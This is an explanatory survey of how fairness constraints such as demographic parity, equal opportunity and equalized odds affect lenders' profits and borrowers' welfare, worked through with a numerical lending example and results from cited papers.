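# How fairness constraints on lenders affect borrower welfare, from simple threshold models to general equilibrium

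## How lenders decide and what fairness criteria require

A fairness constraint requires a lender to treat groups of loan applicants alike in some measurable respect, for instance by approving the same share of each group. The groups are usually ones that anti-discrimination law protects, such as racial groups, or men and women. Lenders now rely heavily on statistical models to judge applicants, and researchers have proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness for these models. Computer scientists have mostly studied how much accuracy or profit lenders lose by meeting each definition, while economists have been more interested in how prices and borrowing change once lenders comply. Both lines of work bear on borrower welfare, meaning whether the constraint leaves the people in each group better or worse off.

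Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) point out in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that a loan ultimately harms a borrower who cannot repay it, so it is not obvious how fairness constraints affect borrowers. A rule that produces more loans may also produce more hardship. How much of each it produces depends on whom the lender adds and whom it drops, so this section starts with the lender's decision.

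### From a score to an approval

A lender uses data on past customers to estimate the probability that each new applicant will repay a loan. It usually expresses this estimate as a credit score, with higher scores for applicants more likely to repay. It then sets an approval threshold, the lowest estimated repayment probability at which it grants a loan, and rejects applicants below it.

The best place for the threshold follows from what the lender stands to gain and lose. Write p for the repayment probability, G for the lender's gain on a loan that the borrower repays, and L for its loss on a loan that ends in default. A loan then brings in p·G on average and costs (1 − p)·L. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, use the same expression for a bank's expected return. Refusing the applicant brings in nothing, so lending pays if

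p·G > (1 − p)·L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L).

The fraction on the right is the break-even threshold. On a $1,000 loan at 25% interest, the lender earns $250 if the borrower repays and loses $1,000 if the borrower defaults and pays nothing back. In units of $250, G is 1 and L is 4, so the lender breaks even when the probability of repayment is 4/5, or 0.8.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a more general version of the formula, which assigns separate values to granting and refusing a loan, both for applicants who would repay and for those who would default. If refusing a good customer causes an additional loss, for example, the lender should be more lenient than the simple formula implies. Their derivation also shows that the formula assumes that gains and losses are the same for every applicant, that the lender cares only about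 averages, and that it has enough capital to fund every loan worth making.

The break-even threshold depends heavily on how much the lender recovers after a default. Drawing on earlier research on loan losses, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, assume a return of about 27% on a good loan, full recovery in 55% of defaults, no recovery in 10%, and partial recovery in the rest. On those figures, a default costs the lender 27.5 cents per euro on average, and the formula gives a break-even threshold of about 0.51. If the lender recovered nothing, the threshold would be about 0.8.

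Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used a figure close to 0.8 in a much-cited case study in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They started from a score of 620, a common US cutoff for prime-rate loans. In their 2003 data, 82% of people with that score avoided default. But they counted a default on any account a person held, because the higher default rate made the illustration clearer. The chance of default on an individual new loan at that score was about 2%.

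### Four criteria

Call the two groups A and B, and let P(approve | A) stand for the share of group A that the lender approves. Demographic parity requires the same share in each group:

P(approve | A) = P(approve | B).

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires a lender to approve the same percentage of applicants in each group. It ignores whether borrowers repay, and most objections to it start there. Hardt and colleagues observe that a lender could comply by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without malice, since a lender with little data on a group will choose badly within it.

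Their alternative, equal opportunity, applies only to people who would repay. Among them, the lender must approve the same share of each group:

P(approve | would repay, A) = P(approve | would repay, B).

Equalized odds, which some authors call separation, adds a matching condition for people who would default:

P(approve | would default, A) = P(approve | would default, B).

A lender with perfect foresight would satisfy both of these criteria, since it would approve every repayer and no defaulter in either group. But it would violate demographic parity whenever the groups repaid at different rates. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, call equalized odds "conservative" for this reason, and warn that if past discrimination has distorted repayment records, a criterion built on those records can carry the distortion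 forward. In practice, lenders also see repayment only from people they lent to, so they must estimate whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Fairness through unawareness works differently. It restricts what goes into the decision and leaves the results alone: the lender leaves group membership, or information closely tied to it, out. Corbett-Davies and Goel write the narrow version as

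d(x) = d(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in group membership,

where d is the decision and x is everything the lender can see about an applicant. The narrow version is easy to satisfy and often achieves little, because other data can reveal the group. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding by the legal scholar Talia Gillis that the variables in US mortgage records, taken together, predict race better than zip code does. The broad version has to settle which variables count as closely tied, and almost everything useful for predicting repayment has some correlation with group membership.

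Corbett-Davies and Goel object to unawareness because leaving the group out can make the risk estimates themselves wrong. In their example from the courts, women in one Florida county reoffended about as often as men whose risk scores were two points lower, so a gender-neutral score overstated women's risk. The same can happen in lending if a given credit history predicts a different chance of default in different groups.

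### A worked example

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for the $1,000 loan, and the lender's score sorts them into three bands. Everyone in a band has the same probability p of repaying, whichever group they belong to. The expected profit on a loan, in units of $250, is p − 4(1 − p).

| Score band | Repayment probability | Expected profit per loan | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
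| Top | 0.9 | +0.5 | 20 | 60 |
| Middle | 0.75 | −0.25 | 30 | 30 |
| Bottom | 0.5 | −1.5 | 50 | 10 |

Without any constraint, the lender approves only the top band, because no other band lies above 0.8. This gives loans to 20 people in A and 60 in B, for a profit of 80 × 0.5 = 40. Unawareness, which requires the lender to ignore group membership, leads to the same decisions because the score band already contains all the information relevant to repayment.

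On average, 65.5 of the 100 applicants in A would repay if they got the loan, compared with 81.5 of those in B. Among those who would repay, the lender approves 18 in A (27%) and 54 in B (66%).

Under demographic parity the lender must approve the same share of each group. It still approves the safest applicants first within each group, so it only has to choose the approval rate. At a rate of 20%, accepting one more person from each group adds a middle-band loan in A, which loses 0.25, and a top-band loan in B, which earns 0.5, for a net gain of 0.25. Each further pair adds the same gain until the middle band of A runs out at 50%. Beyond that, each pair would include a bottom-band loan in A, which loses 1.5, so the lender stops at 50 approvals in each group. Group A yields 20 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.25 = 2.5 and group B yields 50 × 0.5 = 25, for a total of 27.5.

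Liu and colleagues prove the general rule behind this reasoning. The lender raises the common approval rate as long as the profits on the next loan in each group, weighted by group size, add up to more than zero. If B had more than three times as many applicants as A, the extra profit in B would outweigh the losses in A's bottom band, and the lender would raise the approval rate to 60% in both groups.

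The same reasoning applies to equal opportunity, except that the lender must approve the same share of repayers in each group. Approving one more percentage point of A's repayers takes about 0.87 middle-band loans and loses 0.22 units. One more point of B's repayers takes about 0.91 top-band loans and earns 0.45. Raising both shares together is therefore profitable until A's middle band runs out. At that point the lender has approved 50 people in A, including 40.5 of the 65.5 repayers, or 61.8%. Going further would lose nearly 2 units per point. Approving 61.8% of B's repayers takes about 56 loans, all in the top band. Total profit is 2.5 + 28, or 30.5.

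Liu and colleagues show that taking the safest applicants first is still the best policy under this constraint whenever the profit per expected repayer rises with the score. Here that profit is 5 − 4/p, which rises with p, so the condition holds.

Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Under equal opportunity, the lender approves 27.5% of these people in A and 30.3% in B. The lender can close this gap with the smallest loss of profit, while keeping approval rates equal among people who would repay, by lending to two or three people in A's bottom band and to one or two more in B's top band. Profit then falls to about 27.6.

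| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, or unawareness | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 27.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 50 | about 56 | 30.5 |
| Equalized odds | about 53 | about 58 | 27.6 |

In every constrained case the lender ends up with a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved a similar result for judges deciding whom to detain before trial. A single threshold is best without a constraint, but equal detention rates, or equal rates of wrongful detention, require thresholds that depend on the group. They argued that the same logic applies in other fields. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds, however, that when the same share of approved people in each group must have good outcomes, the best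 policy can be to accept only people *below* a cutoff in one of the groups.

The main dispute is over group-specific thresholds. Under demographic parity, the lender in the example turns down ten people in B with a 0.9 chance of repaying but accepts thirty in A with a 0.75 chance. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this unfair. They argue that equally risky people should be treated equally, and that if the groups differ in risk, even a perfectly accurate score will produce unequal error rates. Hardt and colleagues argue that under a single threshold, a poor score harms good applicants whom the lender cannot recognise, whereas equal opportunity shifts the loss to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data. Much therefore depends on how accurate the score is for the group approved less often, and the example assumes that it is accurate.

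The lender's losses in the example are larger than those Hardt and colleagues calculated for 301,536 credit scores from 2003, covering four racial and ethnic groups. In their data, a race-blind threshold kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. In the example, equal opportunity keeps 76%, and equalized odds and demographic parity keep 69% each.

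Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight methods for making scoring models fairer on seven sets of loan data, comparing applicants under 25 with older ones. Bringing the gap in error rates below 0.2 reduced profit by about 5% on average, but closing it completely reduced profit by more than 35%. The gaps in approval rates and error rates nearly always shrank together, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Even so, closing both completely can be impossible. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) works through cases in which equal approval rates force unequal error rates because the groups have different underlying rates of success.

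### Partial and general equilibrium

The example has held the interest rate at 25%, kept the same 200 applicants, and assumed that nobody changes their behaviour. This is a partial-equilibrium analysis, which studies one market while holding prices and behaviour elsewhere fixed. A general-equilibrium analysis lets interest rates, saving, borrowing and repayment all adjust until markets clear, meaning that people want to borrow exactly as much as others want to lend at the going rates. The two analyses treat the 12.5 units of profit lost under demographic parity differently. In the example, the lender just bears the loss. In general equilibrium, the lender might charge more or lend less, savers might then earn a different return and save a different amount, and borrowers facing higher rates might borrow less or default more often. Each of these changes affects the others. Corbett-Davies and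 Goel support a single threshold but warn that it can fail when equilibrium effects outweigh the immediate costs and benefits of a decision. Modelling those effects requires many extra assumptions about how people save, borrow and default, so the fixed-rate calculation remains useful, especially for a constraint that affects only a small part of the market.

Even with interest rates held fixed, the approval figures don't show whether the newly approved borrowers are better off. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both bring 30 more people in group A into credit, all from the middle band. On average, 22 or 23 of them will repay and seven or eight will default. Both criteria count all 30 as approvals and don't measure what happens afterwards, since the standard criteria, as *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) puts it, work "at the point of decision". The lender expects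 to lose 7.5 units on these loans. The borrowers' expected gain or loss depends on how much a repaid loan is worth to them and how much a default harms them, and the table includes neither.

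## Measuring what borrowers in each group gain and lose

To compare the benefit of a repaid loan with the harm of a default, researchers assign each outcome a utility, a number for how much better or worse off the borrower is than in some reference situation. Utility can include more than money. A borrower who defaults may lose a home or the chance to borrow again, and one who repays may have started a business with the loan.

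### From one borrower to a group

The simplest reference situation is refusal, which then has a utility of zero. Let b be the benefit to a borrower who gets a loan and repays it, and h the harm to one who gets a loan and defaults. An applicant with repayment probability p can expect a utility of

p·b − (1 − p)·h.

This has the same form as the lender's expected profit, so the borrower has a break-even point too. The loan makes the borrower better off on average if p > h / (b + h). If repaying is worth +1 and defaulting is worth −2, the borrower breaks even at p = 2/3. With these values, a loan in the worked example has an expected utility of 0.7 in the top band, 0.25 in the middle band and −0.5 in the bottom band.

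The borrower's break-even point depends on what the money is for and how default affects their life, so it can be far from the lender's 0.8. When it is lower, applicants between the two break-even points, like those in the middle band here, would gain from a loan that the lender doesn't want to make, and a fairness constraint can help them. If the borrower's payoff from default is −4 instead, the borrower's break-even point also rises to 0.8, and every loan that loses money for the lender also hurts the borrower on average.

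Researchers make very different assumptions about how much default harms borrowers. In the simulation in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a borrower who repays gains wealth in proportion to the size of the loan, and one who defaults neither gains nor loses. No loan can therefore hurt a borrower, however unlikely repayment is. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) treats default as a harm, because the borrower ends up in debt, and refusal as a small harm, because the applicant has to spend time applying elsewhere. Liu and colleagues measure gains and losses by the expected change in a borrower's credit score.

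Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, assign a utility to each of the four combinations of approval or refusal with repayment or default, so refusal can be worse for people who would have repaid than for people who would have defaulted. Adding the same constant to all four utilities doesn't change whether two groups have equal average utility, so the utility of refusal can be set to zero if it is the same for everyone.

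But b and h must then measure the difference from what the applicant would do without the loan. With default at −4, a middle-band applicant expects −0.25 from borrowing. If being refused would leave them worse off by more than 0.25, perhaps because they would turn to a much more expensive lender, they are better off with the loan. Other lenders therefore affect the calculation, and *Fairness under Competition* (2025) models a borrower's utility as depending on how many offers they receive.

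Moving from individuals to groups takes one more step. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, define the welfare of a group as the average of its members' utilities:

W(A) = E[v · c | A],

where v is a person's utility from a loan, and c is 1 if the lender approves them and 0 if it refuses. This is utilitarian group welfare. Some authors use the sum instead of the average, which makes no difference to comparisons when the groups are the same size. To judge a rule for everyone at once, a regulator can add the groups' welfare together, or count one group more heavily, as in k·W(A) + W(B) with k above 1. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen work in the other direction, from a lender's decisions to the weights that would justify them.

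A borrower's utility can also depend on the size of the loan. In *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025) simulated two groups with the same incomes and the same 50% chance of approval, but with one group asking for $50,000 more on loans averaging $500,000. Equal approval rates give that group about $25,000 more per applicant. Enforcing demographic parity or equalized odds on a trained model widened the gap. A rule that equalized the average amount lent removed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The amount lent is only a rough guide to welfare, though, because a larger loan is also a larger debt.

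### Welfare in the worked example

With 100 applicants in each group and no constraint, 20 people in A get loans with an expected utility of 0.7 each, for a total of 14, and 60 people in B get the same kind of loan, for a total of 42. The other rules give the following.

| Rule | A, default −2 | B, default −2 | A, default −4 | B, default −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14 | 42 | 10 | 30 |
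| Demographic parity | 21.5 | 35 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Equal opportunity | 21.5 | 39.2 | 2.5 | 28 |
| Equalized odds | 20.2 | 40.4 | −1.3 | 28.9 |

Under demographic parity, with default valued at −2, 30 more people in A get loans. On average, 22.5 of them repay and gain 1 each, while 7.5 default and lose 2 each, so the group gains 7.5. Group B loses ten top-band loans worth 0.7 each, or 7 in all. Total welfare rises only from 56 to 56.5, so the main effect is to move welfare from B to A. Equal opportunity raises the total further, to 60.7, because it gives A the same 30 loans but takes only four from B.

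If default lowers a borrower's welfare by 4, the repayers still gain 22.5 but the defaulters lose 30. Group A's welfare falls from 10 to 2.5 under either constraint. Group B's welfare also falls, so no weighting of the two groups makes this an improvement. Equalized odds, which makes the lender approve a few people in A's bottom band, leaves group A worse off than if nobody lent to it.

The lender makes the same decisions whether default changes a borrower's welfare by −2 or −4, and demographic parity closes the approval gap of 40 percentage points either way. A regulator therefore can't tell from approval figures alone which case applies. A goes from gaining to losing once default hurts borrowers more than three times as much as repayment helps them, because the middle band has three repayers for every defaulter. The regulator needs some evidence on this ratio, but a rough estimate may be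 enough if it is clearly above or below three.

### When interest rates and incomes change

Fixed values for b and h only work while the loan's price stays the same. If the lender raises its interest rate to cover the cost of a fairness rule, a repaid loan becomes less valuable to every borrower. Economists often measure this effect with consumer surplus, which is the most each borrower would pay for a loan minus what they do pay, summed over borrowers.

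Suppose three people would pay at most $450, $350 and $280 in interest for the $1,000 loan. At 25% each pays $250, and their total surplus is $200 + $100 + $30 = $330. If the rate rises to 30%, the third person drops out and the other two pay $300 each, leaving a surplus of $150 + $50 = $200. Of the $130 that borrowers lose, $100 goes to the lender as extra interest. The other $30 is the third person's lost surplus, which no one else gains.

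Economists can estimate consumer surplus by observing how much less people borrow when rates rise. But the method relies on borrowers' judgement of what a loan is worth, so it includes the harm of default only to the extent that borrowers expected it. It also counts a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor borrowers.

Models that follow households over many years use a different measure, the consumption equivalent. A lending rule might change a household's interest rate this year, its savings over the next ten years and its chance of default in each of them. The economist works out the household's expected lifetime utility with and without the rule. The consumption equivalent is the permanent percentage rise in consumption, λ, that would make the household as well off without the rule as it is with it:

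E[Σ βᵗ u((1 + λ)·cₜ)] = E[Σ βᵗ u(c′ₜ)].

Here cₜ is consumption in year t without the rule, c′ₜ is consumption with it, u is the utility from a year's consumption, and β is slightly below 1, so later years count for less. If u is the logarithm, and V and V′ are lifetime utility without and with the rule, the equation simplifies to 1 + λ = exp[(1 − β)(V′ − V)]. With β at 0.96, a rise of 0.25 in lifetime utility gives a λ of about 1%. For a household that spends $40,000 a year, that is equivalent to spending an extra $400 every year. A negative λ means the rule makes the household worse off.

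This puts changes in prices, saving and default into a single, understandable unit. If u is logarithmic, an extra dollar matters more to a household with fewer dollars. The result depends on the economist's choice of u and β, and on how the economist combines households, since the average of their individual figures can differ from the single percentage that would compensate the group as a whole.

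### Approval rules as equal-welfare rules

Ben-Porat and colleagues show that demographic parity and equal opportunity both equalise group welfare under particular assumptions about utility, although neither rule is defined in terms of it. A regulator who wants to equalise welfare would choose demographic parity if they assume that every loan is worth 1 to the borrower, whether or not it is repaid. They would choose equal opportunity if they assume that a defaulted loan is worth 0 and a repaid loan is worth 1 divided by the share of repayers in the group. In the worked example, a repaid loan would be worth 1.53 in group A and 1.23 in group B. This scaling makes the highest possible welfare equal to 1 in both groups.

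Neither version includes any harm from default. Baumann and colleagues derive equal opportunity differently, assuming that a loan has the same value in both groups but that the regulator compares only people who would repay. They point out that, for a bank that wants to treat men and women fairly, this implies that only repayers have a claim to be considered and that what happens to defaulters doesn't matter.

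Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, show that two groups with equal approval rates can have different average outcomes. In their example, each applicant has 90,000 in savings and wants a mortgage of 210,000 to buy a house for 300,000. After ten years, a buyer who repays ends up with 310,000 because the house has risen in value. A buyer who defaults has to sell the house for less and ends up with 160,000. Someone who doesn't get a mortgage pays rent and ends up with 190,000. The bank approves 80% of each group, but 95% of approved borrowers in the standard group repay, compared with 90% in the protected group. The average outcome is therefore 280,000 in the standard group and 274,000 in the protected group.

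The protected group is worse off here than the other group, but it still benefits from borrowing. Even at 90% repayment, a mortgage raises the expected outcome by 105,000 compared with renting, so the bank could close the gap by approving about 86% of the protected group. These results depend on house prices rising by a third and on default leaving people only 30,000 behind renters. Under those assumptions, a mortgage has a better expected outcome than renting for anyone with more than a 20% chance of repaying. Fadina and Schmidt also argue for making default less damaging, which would help the protected group most because more of its members default.

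They also prove a more general result about ε-fairness, which allows small differences between groups when exact equality is out of reach. Even a tiny difference in probabilities can produce an arbitrarily large difference in utility if the stakes are high enough. If the relevant utilities differ by at most K and the probabilities by at most ε, the gap in welfare is at most 3εK. A tolerance that is harmless for a small personal loan may therefore be too loose for a mortgage.

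### A regulator who assumes the wrong utility

A regulator can't observe what loans are worth to people, so it has to work with an assumption. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example in which the wrong assumption harms the group the regulator wants to help. A bank gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default, so it lends to people with more than a 2/3 chance of repaying. In the first group, two thirds of people have a 3/4 chance of repaying and the rest have a 1/4 chance. In the second, one third are certain to repay and the rest are certain to default. The bank therefore approves two thirds of the first group and one third of the second.

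Suppose a loan benefits everyone equally, so the second group is the disadvantaged one. The regulator mistakenly thinks that only repaid loans benefit borrowers and imposes equal opportunity. By that standard, the second group is better off, because the bank approves all of its repayers but only 6/7 of the first group's. The most profitable way for the bank to comply is to refuse one in seven of the applicants in the second group who are certain to repay. The second group's approval rate and welfare fall from 1/3 to 2/7, and the first group gains nothing.

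The regulator went wrong by misidentifying the disadvantaged group. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if the assumed and true utilities agree on which group has lower welfare, then equalising assumed welfare never reduces that group's true welfare. The bank's most profitable common welfare level always lies between the two groups' previous levels, so the disadvantaged group's assumed welfare can't fall. The bank's best way of raising it is to add loans while keeping the existing ones, so nobody in that group loses a loan and some may get one.

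The last step in the proof, that extra loans can't reduce the group's true welfare, holds only if each loan has a non-negative expected utility for the borrower. Ben-Porat and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a rational person wouldn't apply for a loan that they expected to make them worse off. They add that their results still hold when expected utilities are negative, but the worked example shows that this one doesn't. With default at −4, A is the disadvantaged group by both approvals and true welfare, and demographic parity still cuts its welfare from 10 to 2.5. The theorem therefore covers borrowers who judge their chances well, but not people who apply because they are desperate or overoptimistic.

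They also derive a version for a regulator who knows roughly how valuable loans are. If the assumed utilities are always within a factor α of the true ones, and the groups' assumed welfare differs by a factor of more than α², the constraint helps the group that is truly worse off. For example, if the assumed utilities are within a factor of 1.5, it is enough for one group's assumed welfare to be more than 2.25 times the other's. This result can't cover demographic parity if default harms borrowers, because demographic parity assumes a utility of +1 for a defaulter when the true utility is negative.

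### Objections to adding up utilities

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, review the standard objections to utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. One objection is that nobody knows how to compare well-being between people. The same loan might matter far more to one borrower than to another, and asking them won't settle the comparison, because people differ in how they describe their own lives.

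This objection affects some of the results above more than others. To find out whether group A gains from a constraint, we only need to compare the benefit of repaying with the harm of default for the same kind of borrower. We need to compare groups only when weighing A's gain against B's loss, and the result can then be fragile. Demographic parity raises total welfare by only 0.5 when default is valued at −2, and the total would fall if loans were worth 10% less to people in A than to people in B. Dropping utilities doesn't avoid the problem, since demographic parity already treats every loan as equally valuable. Fadina and Schmidt use their utilities as common benchmarks for comparing groups and make no claim about how any individual experiences an outcome.

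A plain sum also takes no account of who gets what. Welfare of 14 for A and 42 for B adds up to the same total as 28 for each. Card and Smith note that diminishing returns soften this problem, because an extra dollar does more good for a poor person, so maximising the total already favours giving it to them. Other researchers replace the sum with a rule that looks at the distribution directly. Baumann and colleagues describe several, which philosophers have debated for decades:

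- Egalitarian rules require equal welfare in each group.
- Worst-off-first rules, also called maximin rules, make the welfare of the worst-off group as high as possible. The best-known defence of this idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls.
- Prioritarian rules maximise a weighted sum that counts the worst-off group more heavily.
- Sufficientarian rules require every group to reach some minimum level.

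The rules lead to very different decisions in the worked example. The table below assumes that default has a value of −2, that the lender can fund every loan, and that it complies in the most profitable way. In the last row, a planner chooses the loans and ignores profit.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20 | 60 | 14 | 42 | 40 |
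| Equal welfare | 20 | 20 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum welfare of 20 | 44 | 60 | 20 | 42 | 34 |
| Worst-off group first | 50 | 60 | 21.5 | 42 | 32.5 |
| Highest sum | 50 | 90 | 21.5 | 49.5 | 25 |

Requiring equal welfare does the most harm. Each unit of welfare for A costs the lender 1 unit of profit, while each unit for B earns it about 0.71, so the lender won't raise both together. Instead, it leaves A's welfare unchanged and refuses 40 good borrowers in B. Philosophers' levelling-down objection is that equality can require making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Baumann and colleagues suggest requiring equality only if no group ends up worse off than it was without a constraint. Equality can't meet that condition here, because no set of loans can raise A's welfare above 21.5, and B's starts at 42.

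The worst-off-first rule gives A as much welfare as demographic parity does, without making B worse off. It also costs the lender less, since the lender can keep its ten most profitable borrowers in B. Parity rules tie approvals in one group to approvals in the other, and the cheapest way for the lender to comply includes refusing good applicants in the group with more approvals.

The weights on each group's welfare matter more when the lender's funds are limited. If the lender could fund only 80 loans, each middle-band loan in A would replace a top-band loan in B, so A would gain 0.25 units of welfare and B would lose 0.7. The switch would raise the weighted sum only if A's welfare counted more than 2.8 times as heavily as B's.

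Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, study this kind of fixed budget with a formula called alpha fairness, which adds up u^(1−α)/(1−α) over everyone, where u is a person's expected utility, and uses the logarithm of u when α is 1. At α = 0 it is the ordinary sum of utilities, and as α grows it approaches the worst-off-first rule. In most of their scenarios, a fairly small α is enough to justify equal approval rates. For instance, with 60% of applicants approved, an α of 0.83 is enough in a scenario where the disadvantaged group gains somewhat less from approval. At α = 1, a widely used setting, maximising the formula often means approving a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of everyone else.

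The result changes when a loan can harm the borrower. In the mortgage scenario, borrowers who fail to repay are evicted, and a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with a loan. As α increases, the group's approval rate rises towards two thirds and stops there. If the bank has to approve 80% of all applicants, no value of α equalizes approval rates, because equal rates would require lending to people whom the loan would hurt.

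Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, tested several of these formulas on 1,000 German credit records, in which 65% of people under 35 and 76% of older people had good credit. They divided a limited budget among 200 test applicants. Maximising total utility gave older applicants a larger share of the money they had asked for than younger applicants received. Maximising the sum of logarithms narrowed this gap but reduced the total amount lent. The test is small, with five random splits of one dataset, and the loan requests are made up. It also gives a defaulted loan a utility of zero, so it can't show whether the extra loans to younger applicants would have hurt them.

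### Choosing without knowing one's own position

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) uses a thought experiment that Rawls made famous. A person chooses between decision systems knowing that they will be one of the people judged, but not which one. A risk-averse person would care about the risk of a bad outcome as well as the average outcome. The paper therefore scores a system by the expected utility of a randomly chosen, risk-averse person.

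"Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance" compares a system that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure of inequality ranks the first system higher. The paper's measure ranks the second higher, because four people gain between 0.1 and 0.5 while the fifth loses only 0.02. The paper derives its formula from requirements in welfare economics, such as that a change that benefits everyone must count as an improvement, that it mustn't matter who holds which position, and that doubling all the benefits mustn't change the ranking. Together with a few others, these requirements leave a single family of formulas, which has the worst-off-first rule at one extreme.

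In the worked example, a risk-neutral person who doesn't know which of the 200 applicants they will be has an expected welfare of 0.28 without a constraint, 0.2825 under demographic parity and about 0.30 under equal opportunity. A risk-averse person gives default more weight. For them, demographic parity becomes worse than no constraint once default counts for more than about 2.1 times the benefit of repaying, and equal opportunity becomes worse at about 2.7 times. Group A gains from both rules until default counts for 3 times the benefit, so a person who doesn't know which applicant they will be would reject both rules at a lower weight on default than group A would.

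Heidari and colleagues tested their measure on criminal-justice and crime data. It assigns the greatest benefit to someone who receives a better prediction than they deserve. In lending, that would be a borrower who gets a loan and defaults, so the measure would need changing.

### Equal treatment as a right

Some critics reject weighing outcomes because they believe equally risky people have a right to equal treatment, even when violating it would produce more welfare. On this view, the ten applicants in B whom demographic parity turns away have a complaint, whatever happens to total welfare. Card and Smith describe such views as limits on which policies are allowed, and they count fairness through unawareness among them. Opponents reply that these limits are hard to justify without pointing to their consequences, and that following them can leave people worse off.

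The two views don't always conflict. In the worked example, the rule that maximizes total borrower welfare approves everyone with a repayment probability of at least 0.75, regardless of group. It treats equally risky people alike and raises the welfare of both groups by 7.5. The approval gap stays at 40 points, so the rule fails demographic parity, and the lender's profit drops from 40 to 25. If a default lowers a borrower's welfare by 4, the welfare-maximizing threshold is 0.8, the same as the lender's own.

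This agreement depends on a loan being worth the same in both groups. If members of a disadvantaged group gain more from credit, perhaps because they have fewer alternatives, maximizing total welfare requires a lower threshold for them, so a regulator has to choose between total welfare and equal treatment.

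## Theory with fixed interest rates

The simplest models hold the interest rate fixed, so a constraint can change who gets a loan but not what the loan costs. Most of this work builds on Liu and colleagues, who judge a lending rule by what it does to a group's average credit score. In their model, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by g points, a default lowers it by d points, and a refusal leaves it alone. An approved applicant with repayment probability p can expect a change of

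p·g − (1 − p)·d,

which has the same form as borrower utility in the previous section. They follow the groups through a single round of lending. Over longer periods, they argue, changes in the wider economy could swamp the effect of the lending rule.

### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's average score against the share of the group's applicants that a lender approves, starting with the safest. They call the graph the outcome curve. It starts at zero because approving nobody changes nobody's score, and it rises as long as the next applicant's score is expected to increase. Each applicant is riskier than the one before and so adds less, which means that once the curve turns down, it keeps falling.

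In the worked example, with default valued at −2, group A's welfare rises to 14 once the lender has approved the top band and to 21.5 once it has also approved the middle band, then falls to −3.5 if it approves everyone. Four approval rates divide the curve of welfare against the approval rate into regions.

| Point on A's curve | Default −2 | Default −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the lender chooses without a constraint | 20% | 20% |
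| Rate at which A's welfare peaks | 50% | 20% |
| Higher rate at which A is back to its unconstrained welfare | 65% | 20% |
| Rate at which A's total gain has fallen to zero | 93% | about 52% |

A constraint that puts A's approval rate between the first and third points causes relative improvement, meaning A does better than it would without the constraint. Between the third and fourth points it causes relative harm, because A still gains from borrowing but gains less than it would without the constraint. Beyond the fourth point it causes active harm, and A would be better off with no loans. With default at −4, the first three points coincide, so every extra loan causes relative harm.

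Liu and colleagues assume that any loan that is profitable for the lender also helps the borrower on average. This holds when the lender's loss from default, relative to its gain from repayment, is larger than the borrower's. That is plausible for an unsecured loan, where the bank risks the whole principal to earn some interest. An unconstrained lender therefore stops at or before the peak of the curve and never does active harm. It often stops well short of the peak, which is why a constraint can help. The assumption is weaker when lenders recover much of their money. With the recovery figures that Kozodoi and colleagues used, the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of about 0.51, while a borrower who loses twice as much from default as they gain from repayment breaks even at 0.67. Unconstrained lending could then overshoot the peak.

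### Where each criterion lands

Under demographic parity, the common approval rate depends on the relative size of the groups. In the worked example, if A makes up between a quarter and two-thirds of applicants, the rate is 50%, the peak of A's curve. If A is larger, lending to its middle band costs too much, so the lender cuts B's approval rate to 20% instead. A then gains nothing, and B loses two-thirds of its loans. If A makes up less than a quarter, the lender raises both rates to 60%, and A's welfare per 100 applicants falls from 21.5 to 16.5.

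Liu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the lender would approve more of B than of A, and more lending could raise A's welfare, then demographic parity improves A's outcome for some range of population shares. As A's share shrinks, the common rate moves towards the rate the lender would choose for B alone, so a small group can receive far more loans than is good for it. If 70 people in B were in the top band instead of 60, the common rate for a small group A would be 70%, and A's welfare would be 11.5, below the 14 it has without a constraint. If 95 people in B were in the top band, A's welfare would be −1.

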